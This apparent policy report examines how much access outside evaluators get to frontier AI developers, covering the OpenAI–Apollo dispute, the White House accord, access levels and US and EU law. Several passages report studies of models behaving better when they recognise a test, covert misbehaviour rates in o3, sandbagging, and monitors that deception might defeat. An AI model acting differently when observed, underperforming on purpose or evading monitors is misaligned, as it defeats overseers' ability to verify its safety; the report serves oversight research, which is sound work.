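OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and can seek an official statement about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. By the benchmark that Charnock and colleagues propose, the November agreements do not provide the employee-like access that Altman promised in September, though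 a cautious first phase is defensible, since nobody has much experience of these arrangements.

Mowshowitz criticises the gap but calls the four organisations good choices and is glad that OpenAI took them on voluntarily.

By early December OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public about what they had agreed. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Then Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and said he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks were continuing (Faisal, *OpenAI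 Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

The word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI's plan had two stages, so it could be offering narrow access at first with more to follow, while Apollo fears that the narrow access is all it will get. If Meinke is right about the full scope, most of the assessment could not be done. Data from one part of one model's training could support a limited finding about what that part rewarded, but could not show whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, which would require the records of that use. Nightingale's researchers likewise concluded that the access on offer was insufficient to assess the claims. Even if OpenAI widens the access later, a long negotiation would use up much of a four-month placement.

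Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight on the grounds that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and has argued that companies can keep themselves safe by hosting organisations like Apollo. That argument is stronger if those organisations can complete their evaluations.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump announced that leading AI executives had signed an accord on safety standards. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported that the standards were voluntary and that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the companies would carry out internal risk reviews and bring in external auditors, but it was unclear how anyone would enforce this.

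In December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. The signatories are SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December 2026, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance.

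Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract and leave the checking for later. The accord also relies on hired auditors, so a public-interest evaluator gets a role only if a company wants one.

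OpenAI presents its November agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the company did not mention Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access, and worries that it is retreating to the weaker commitment. The accord is easier to satisfy, but it covers companies that had made no comparable promise, and its dates let outsiders see whether the companies have at least taken the first steps.

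### Testing by governments

Governments also depend on the companies' consent. Since 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later became CAISSI. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same. The technology news site The Next Web reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations with a staff of fewer than 200. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards so the centre could test for dangerous abilities in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Most outsiders get less access than this, probably partly because their work doesn't have the same national security purpose.

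The agreements are not contracts, and a company can withdraw at any time. They give the centre no power to demand a model or to delay its release. The blocked releases that ARI described suggest that the government can still put pressure on companies in other ways. An evaluator outside government has no comparable influence.

In September, Britain's AI Security Institute found that it could do little without a developer's agreement. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing, which raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models. On the day of the report, Anthropic also promised "wide-ranging access" to the organisation that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic was willing to accept outside scrutiny but chose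 who would provide it, and it turned down a state institute with its own technical staff.

### What an evaluator could enforce

| Who gets in | To what | For how long | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited pre-release testers | Unreleased models, usually through an interface | A limited period before launch | The developer sets the timing and depth |
| METR, at four developers | Internal models and private information | February to March 2026 | Any of the companies could decline another round |
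| METR at Anthropic, first pilot | Some agent monitoring and security systems | Three weeks | Finished |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Evidence about the Hugging Face incident | Six days | Finished |
| METR at Anthropic, since the pledge | Employee-like access, by Anthropic's account | Ongoing | Anthropic, unless a contract prevents it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Evidence on four claims, with the scope in dispute | Four months | OpenAI need not renew |
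| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Six weeks | OpenAI need not renew |
| METR at OpenAI, since November | The largest reinforcement learning run | A first phase on that run | OpenAI need not agree to more |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models in training | A continuing collaboration | OpenAI need not extend it |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Whatever each company's contract allows | No deadline for finishing | The company that hires them |
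| The US government's testing centre, at five developers | Models before release | Until a company withdraws | Any of the companies, at any time |

Very little of this would help an evaluator that a developer had turned away. The chief executives made their pledges to the public, and no evaluator could use them to demand access. The accord is an understanding between companies and the White House. The government testing agreements are not binding, and they concern a government body rather than independent evaluators.

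The signed agreements at OpenAI are the best candidates. Transluce could reasonably object if OpenAI provided no internal-only model, since the agreed terms include at least one. But it could not claim a breach if OpenAI refused further access, because the terms leave that decision to OpenAI. Apollo may have a similar problem. In its announcement, OpenAI offered "selected" models and "relevant" training data, and if the contract uses the same words, the two could argue at length about what Apollo is owed.

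Transluce also has a procedure for taking disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can approach the committee directly if that fails. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the foundation's board. The committee might well overrule an obstructive manager, but an evaluator that lost there would have no regulator to turn to.

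The evaluators' main leverage is publicity. Both Apollo and Transluce kept the right to tell the public about the limits on their work, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. OpenAI's head of research publicly answered Meinke's complaint within days, probably faster than a court would have acted. However, publicity works only on a company that cares about its reputation for safety, and an evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be given access again.

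Voluntary access has still been useful. It led to the discovery of weaknesses at Anthropic and an outside account of a serious incident at OpenAI, and it put evaluators inside both companies within months of the September pledges. A statute drafted in 2024 might have guaranteed only interface testing, because hardly anyone was then asking for more. But these results come from companies that agreed to be examined, on subjects they agreed to open up, so they provide little evidence of what an evaluator would find at a developer that preferred to keep it out.

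## How much access does a sound evaluation need, and can it be given safely?

A law requiring developers to admit evaluators would also have to specify what access they get. OpenAI and Apollo are already arguing about the scope of an agreement they both signed, and a statute that promised only "access" would invite similar disputes. A workable guarantee would need to specify at least which versions of a model evaluators may test, how far into its internals they may look, what information they receive, how long they have, how much computing power they get, and which staff must answer their questions.

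An evaluation's result can depend on which version of the model evaluators test. To learn what a model could do if its safeguards failed, evaluators need a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. They may also need versions saved earlier in training. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If the developer keeps changing the model during the test, the evaluators' report may describe a version that nobody will use.

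Time is often the tightest limit on an evaluation. Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run only the tests they already have, because designing new ones and fixing failed runs take longer.

Brundage and colleagues add that auditors need technical help from the company and enough computing power to repeat their tests. They want an independent mediator to settle disputes over access quickly. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as established auditing standards allow. This remedy doesn't require a court, but it would work only on a company that wants a favourable report.

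### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) combine model access, information and time into three levels. They believe these levels match the degrees of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice, which does not define the term.

Access Level 1 is black-box access with basic information. Evaluators can question the model, read its raw reasoning, switch its safety filters on and off, and test helpful-only and earlier versions. The developer tells them which topics it included in or left out of the training data, what standing instructions the model receives, and whether its own tests conflicted. Evaluators have at least 20 working days. This level suits a minor update or a model that poses little risk, and it should reveal the more obvious dangers.

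Access Level 2 adds grey-box access, which lets evaluators see the probabilities from which the model picks its words, change how it picks them, and train it further on their own data. The developer also explains its testing methods in detail. The probabilities give a more precise estimate from fewer attempts, because an evaluator can see that a harmful answer was likely even if the model didn't give it. Further training can bring out abilities that the developer's safety training has hidden.

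At Access Level 3, evaluators can observe and alter the model's internal activity. They also receive full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data, and they have more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the results. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, but they thought developers could clearly provide Level 2.

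More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. A hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave is very hard to find by asking the model questions, even for someone who has seen the whole training set. Extra documents also help little if evaluators don't have time to read them.

### How confident can a report be?

An evaluator's access limits what it can honestly conclude. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of a whole company, with very rough cost estimates.

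| Assurance | Time and access | What it could find | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; mostly model outputs and selected documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that are harder to bring out; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| Moderate | Months; some model internals, records, and interviews across the company | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas nobody sampled; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
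| High | Years; full internals and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

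After a limited audit, the auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding would not establish that the system can't help with cyberattacks. A moderate audit could also confirm that the company ran its tests as described and followed its own release procedure. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would be too short for a moderate audit.

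The paper recommends limited assurance for all frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It treats very high assurance, which might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China, as infeasible for now. Some of its contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo, so they stand to benefit from demand for them. But whoever does the audits, lawmakers should not promise the public that outsiders have verified a company's safety if the law grants only interface access for a few weeks.

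### Does deeper access find more?

A 2024 paper comparing black-box, grey-box and white-box access for AI audits argued that testing outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every input, so rare failures are easy to miss, and the evaluator's own test questions may be biased. With full access, an evaluator can search for weaknesses automatically, study the mechanism behind bad behaviour, and train the model further to expose dormant abilities.

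In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much difference access makes. They trained small neural networks (probes) to act as auditors, varying how much of a model's internals each probe could see, how many queries it had, and how large the probe was. They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

Access hardly mattered in the first task, where the probe had to estimate a fairness gap (the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people). Except with the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them.

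The second task was to catch a developer that cheated by answering some queries with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Adding the raw score behind each answer improved detection by 0.08 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two of the model's three internal layers then added 0.06 and 0.05, while the third added almost nothing. This result matters especially for a legal right of access, because a developer forced to admit evaluators may have more reason to cheat than one that invited them.

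In the third task, probes had to detect lies told by four language models with publicly available weights. With 3,000 examples but no access to the internals, they scored 0.90. With access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92 with only 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. For this kind of audit, access to a small part of the internals might give an evaluator nearly everything it needs while exposing much less of the developer's property than full access would.

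However, the lie detectors did not generalise well. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind of lie, more access made them worse, perhaps because they learned details specific to their training examples.

The first two tasks used tiny models, and none of the tasks used a frontier model. Goyal and colleagues also did not test access to weights or training data, and better methods might get more out of the same resources. The exact numbers may therefore not carry over to frontier audits. The finding that different audits need different things is more likely to hold, and it is a reason not to write a single level of access into law for every purpose.

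### When the model recognises the test

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that evaluators therefore need access to models' internals.

Its main evidence comes from an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model wrote before acting. When they removed passages about whether it was being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An outsider cannot edit the reasoning this way through an ordinary black-box interface.

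Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either, because the model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition that it put into words. Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume models always know they are being tested. Both rates are far lower than that assumption implies, though it may be a sensible precaution when the possible harm is severe.

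To see what each level of access adds, suppose a developer claims that its model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

An evaluator with access only to the public product could compare how the model behaves on tasks that look like tests and on realistic ones. But the tasks would differ in other ways too, and the product's filters might hide any difference in behaviour.

At Access Level 1, the evaluator could read the model's reasoning and separate the runs in which it mentions a test. At Mythos Preview's rates, 1,000 runs would include about eight such runs, too few for a reliable comparison. In about 65 others, the model would recognise the test without mentioning it, and those runs would be mixed in with the rest. The evaluator might find grounds for doubting the claim but couldn't confirm it.

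With Access Level 2, the evaluator could train the model further to treat test settings as real, then check whether harmful actions became more likely. If the developer also let the evaluator edit the model's reasoning, which Level 2 does not specifically include, it could repeat the o3 experiment. A jump like the one from 13.2% to 24.2% would refute the claim. If nothing changed, the claim would have some support, but the model might still be recognising tests silently.

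At Access Level 3, the evaluator could look in the model's internal activity for unspoken recognition that it is being tested, suppress that recognition, and run the tests again. If the model behaved equally well across many varied tasks, the developer's claim would have good support, but not proof. A detector might miss unfamiliar forms of recognition, as the lie detectors missed unfamiliar lies, and suppressing the signal might change something else in the model. To learn how the model behaves in real use, the evaluator would also need records of that use, which none of the three levels provides.

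Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to whatever a company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. This rule wouldn't become obsolete as quickly as a fixed list of techniques, but a company that did little internal testing would have to give outsiders very little access.

### The security objection

Developers worry that each extra form of access creates another way to lose or damage a model. The most detailed study of this risk is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The study drew on 39 experts, including some from frontier developers, and rated how much each type of access contributes to each type of risk. Google supported the project. The table gives some of the ratings,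 with a dash where the study gave none.

| What the evaluator can reach | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Internals, read only | High | – | Medium | High |
| Internals, with the ability to change them | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
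| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |

The ability to change a model's internals ranked as the riskiest form of access overall. Black-box access also carries some risk, because someone who collects enough outputs can use them to train an imitation. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after the work ends make every other risk worse. A developer that refused white-box access would therefore still need to guard against imitation and misused accounts.

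The ratings are expert judgements, and the paper says they are open to revision. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the real incidents it describes did not involve evaluators. In the closest case, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the whole model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Evaluators rarely need a developer to give up control of its model, as Meta did. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let outsiders run specified operations on them through an interface, even for some white-box work. This doesn't remove every risk. Researchers have worked out details of a model's design from the probabilities it returned, and an evaluator that works for several developers could carry knowledge from one to another. Hurel and colleagues recommend checking an evaluator's security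 before granting access, giving it only the access its task requires, logging what it does, and having its accounts expire automatically.

Other fields already handle similar problems. Charnock and colleagues point to measures used by bank supervisors and medicines inspectors, such as on-site reading rooms, escorts and staff screening. Under the "managed access" rule for international nuclear inspections, a state can restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, as long as they can still reach a credible conclusion. The same principle would be useful for AI, because it lets a developer choose how to protect its secrets without letting it defeat the inspection. However, bank and nuclear inspectors are public officials with legal duties of confidentiality, and a private evaluator with a statutory right of access would need comparable duties. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*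 (2025) also suggests that national authorities accredit evaluators.

Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that watches them could learn the questions and train its next model to pass. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that it is hard to trust an evaluation's independence or results without protection for both sides. One possible solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer in which a test can run without either party seeing the other's material. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the trials covered only small systems not in commercial use. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a Google DeepMind pilot of evaluations in cryptographically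 secure environments in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

Security concerns therefore justify controls on how evaluators work more strongly than they justify excluding them. Most of the safeguards needed for Access Level 2 already exist. Level 3 calls for more caution, particularly where evaluators can change a model, and on-site work may be the best option there until the technology matures. If the law guaranteed access, someone other than the developer would still need to decide when an evaluator has become a security risk.

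### Access is not evidence

In September, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised a different concern, which is how to make sure evaluation results are useful now that leading companies have promised access. An evaluator could spend months inside a company, see everything it asked for, and still fail to answer an important question.

One way to avoid this is to treat an evaluation as a scientific experiment. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. In one of the post's examples, researchers find less of a protein in treated cells and conclude that the treatment suppresses its production. But the cells might be making as much as before and breaking it down faster. Similarly, a model that rarely misbehaves in tests may be well behaved, or it may have recognised that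 it was being tested.

In its plan for OpenAI, Apollo starts from claims, such as that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, and then asks for the evidence needed to test them. Some claims need a lot of evidence. Suppose evaluators read the records of 300 randomly chosen sessions of internal use and find no attempt at subversion. They can be 95% confident that such attempts occur in fewer than about 1% of sessions, but if the company has run a million sessions, that could still mean almost 10,000 attempts. To support "never", someone would have to search all the records automatically, and the result would be only as good as the monitor used. Evaluators would therefore have to test the monitor first, perhaps by planting examples and counting how many it catches.

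With this approach, a developer can see why an evaluator wants a particular record, which should make requests easier to justify and narrow. Readers can also see which claims remain untested. But a developer that writes its own claims may choose easy ones, and an evaluator that tests only those may miss a danger they leave out. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria and widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected.

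A law could use the same approach and entitle evaluators to whatever evidence they need to test a developer's safety claims. The entitlement would adapt as models and testing methods changed. However, a developer could then reduce the evidence it had to provide by claiming less, so the law would also have to list some claims that every frontier developer must make and defend.

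## What do the laws of the United States and the European Union grant evaluators?

None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union entitles a public-interest evaluator to examine a frontier model on its own initiative. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to choose and hire an outside auditor and give it access to their records. In the EU, the European Commission can demand access to a model and appoint outside experts to test it.

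### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper, in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. The requirement applies to "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the audit duty begins.

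The Act covers only extreme risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. An auditor would so have little reason to look at privacy or discrimination.

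Illinois limits how far a developer can avoid scrutiny by claiming less about safety, by requiring its framework to cover ten subjects. These include how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it uses third parties to assess risk. But the developer sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosures, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass the audit by following it.

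### What the auditor can see

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The Act does not mention access to models or interviews with staff. An auditor would have a good case for interviews, because it must assess the company's internal controls and whether senior staff have enough authority to carry them out. It could also argue that checking some of the developer's statements requires running a model, but a less ambitious auditor might satisfy the law by only reading documents.

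To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, sign confidentiality terms, and accept limits on copying or taking notes. A ban on notes could make a long technical audit very difficult. Brundage and colleagues recommend appointing someone to settle such disputes quickly, but the Act does not do so.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on its findings. The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract would. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would rule out such a contract. A non-profit with the right expertise could do the audit in Illinois, but only if a developer chose it, and the developer could choose someone else the following year.

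In Hohfeld's terms, the auditor seems to have a claim to the materials. It would struggle to enforce that claim under the Act, which creates no private right to sue and leaves penalties to the state's Attorney General. The Act does not list refusing to hand over documents among the violations that carry a penalty, so the Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without those documents did not meet the law's requirements.

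If a developer withholds information, the auditor's best remedy may be to say so in its report, which must already describe the auditor's methods and the information it reviewed.

### What the public sees

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

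DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer only has to keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. But the Act exempts any unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of them. The Act gives the auditor no right to publish.

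Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, a moderate audit would cost at least as much as the first penalty, so skipping one audit could be cheaper than paying for a good one. But most large companies would probably want to avoid the publicity of a penalty. A company that wanted to save money could still comply by buying a quick, cheaper audit, because the Act sets no minimum length or level of assurance beyond a reference to generally accepted auditing standards.

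The law firm Cooley says audits can also help developers by revealing weaknesses before they lead to a lawsuit and by reassuring customers and investors. But it warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court, and it advises developers to review the role of legal privilege. A company that follows this advice may be reluctant to have auditors write down the problems it shows them.

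### Evaluators whom nobody has hired

An evaluator without an audit contract gets much less from the Illinois Act. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but it could comply by reporting that none were. Under the Act, giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can bring in testers before publishing the report that deployment requires. This provision does not entitle any evaluator to access.

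Any member of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Officials must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The definition of an incident also excludes much of what evaluators find. Most of the categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception. A non-profit that caught a model scheming in such an evaluation would therefore have no incident to report.

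This exclusion has a sensible purpose. Without it, a developer might have to report successful red-teaming exercises to the state within 72 hours, and might then commission fewer.

Evaluators' published findings could still have some legal effect. The Act bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. If an outside test contradicted what a developer had told the public, the Attorney General could investigate. But the evaluator could not bring the case itself, and the Act's whistleblower protections cover employees, not outside testers.

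### Other states and Congress

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. Those two laws also make large developers publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and report serious incidents to the state, but neither requires an audit. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

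The other differences mostly concern employees and enforcement. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, but New York's RAISE Act has no such provisions. New York and Illinois can impose larger penalties for repeated violations. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and Illinois but 15 days in California, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues.

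An outside evaluator in California or New York can read a developer's published claims and test whether the public product matches them. This is most useful when the company has described its safeguards in detail, but the evaluator has no better access than any other customer. The developer owes its duties to the state and the public, so evaluators benefit only as members of the public.

Virginia has not gone as far. Its SB 384 directs state officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations would be feasible and what effect it would have. The law could lead to a role for these organizations, but it does not yet give them one.

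Two members of Congress, one from each party, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper reports that under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee independent verification organizations, which large frontier developers would hire as auditors. A licence would allow a non-profit to do audits, and perhaps give it some protection if the government tried to withdraw the licence unfairly, but it would not guarantee that any developer would hire it. Like the Illinois law, the draft puts a duty on the developer and lets the developer choose which evaluator benefits.

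The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is also before the House. On 29 September 2026, the day President Trump announced the voluntary White House accord, opponents in the Senate reportedly blocked a bill on the review of frontier models. None of these proposals gives evaluators any rights unless Congress enacts it.

A federal law could also override the Illinois audit requirement. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The Illinois Act lets developers follow federal rules instead only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as its own, among other conditions. Congress could remove that safeguard by pre-empting state law.

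### The European Commission's right of access

The EU's AI Act creates a much stronger right of access, but gives it to the Commission. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents supplied by its developer do not show whether the developer is complying with the law. It may also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

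The Commission can then require the developer to provide access to the model, and it may appoint independent experts to test it. The fines are much higher than in Illinois. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* puts the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

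Article 92 is vague about what access means, mentioning only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission published a draft of more detailed rules in March 2026 and adopted the final version, *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in July. The regulation has been in force since 10 August and lets the Commission request a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that runs it, the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test, and any level of access that the developer's own employees have.

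On paper, this is the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive promised evaluators in September, and a developer that refuses it can be fined. The developer must also make sure technical limits do not seriously impede the work. If the Commission needs to keep its tests secret, it can order the developer to turn off any logging that would record them.

The Commission can find experts through an open call, keep a standing list, hire them through public procurement, or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider the expert's earlier work for the Commission, which might make the expert too dependent on the regulator.

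If the Commission wanted help from METR, Apollo Research or Transluce in the year after their November agreements with OpenAI, the rule would require it to take those contracts into account. The contracts would count against the three organisations, even though few others have as much relevant experience, but would not automatically exclude them.

An appointed expert works on the Commission's behalf and has no separate claim against the developer. The expert must protect confidential information, and the regulation does not provide for publishing the results. The Commission can end an appointment if serious new doubts arise about the expert's independence, if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if the developer clearly proves that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. This short list of grounds may give experts some protection from arbitrary dismissal, but they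 have no right to be appointed.

### What the Future of Life Institute wanted changed

The Future of Life Institute largely supported the March draft. In the institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed the broad access powers and the logging rule. Uuk cited METR's warning that its preliminary test of OpenAI's o3 model could not rule out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and made seven recommendations. The Commission's final regulation, the closest thing to a reply, adopted only part of what the institute had asked for.

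| What the institute asked for | What the final regulation provides |
|---|---|
| Stricter independence rules, including public declarations of interest, a 12-month ban on joining developers afterwards, and compulsory removal of compromised experts | A declaration of interest and a discretionary power to remove experts; no ban on joining developers afterwards |
| Emergency orders that expressly cover models already on the market and remain available after proceedings open | Emergency orders before proceedings open; no express mention of models already on the market |
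| Confidentiality for complainants' identities by default | No specific rule |
| Clear grounds and procedures for recurring penalties | References to such penalties, but no grounds or procedures |
| Published summaries of findings, and a formal way for civil society and researchers to submit evidence | Neither |
| Evaluation periods that reflect a model's complexity and risk | No minimum period |
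| Access to models both with and without safeguards | No express mention, though the general wording could cover both |

The European Medicines Agency considers its experts' ties to industry over three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks for declarations covering five years. Uuk thought similar rules would exclude too many qualified people while AI evaluation is still a small field. The institute therefore proposed letting people come directly from developers until August 2028, with stricter rules on past ties after that. It also wanted the Commission to consider research funding, free computing power and seats on advisory boards, because an evaluator can depend on a developer without a contract.

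The request for published findings and outside evidence matters most for formal standing. Uuk pointed out that interested third parties can already submit observations in EU competition cases. The final regulation gives the developer at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings against it and a right to see the Commission's file, but it gives neither right to a non-profit that has tested the same model.

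The Commission has reasons to treat the developer and outside evaluators differently. The developer faces a fine and must be able to defend itself, and an open file could expose trade secrets or dangerous technical details. These are good reasons to control access to the file, but weaker reasons for having no formal way to receive evaluators' evidence, since evaluators can submit evidence without seeing the developer's secrets.

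### Who can raise an alarm in the EU

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. Article 90 of the AI Act lets the panel send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. The alert must explain the panel's reasons, describe the facts, and identify a contact at the developer. It can also include information the panel has gathered on its own initiative. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must agree to the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*.

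After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter. An explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, is more definite and describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations. But a preamble does not create duties by itself, so an alert does not oblige anyone to respond and therefore falls short of an objection power. It still carries more weight than a letter from a researcher, because Article 92 mentions alerts as a reason to begin an evaluation.

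The Commission appoints individuals to the panel for renewable two-year terms. They cannot work for a provider or have a contract with one while they serve, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. An organisation such as Apollo Research cannot issue an alert, but it could send its findings to a panel member, who would then have to persuade a majority of the others.

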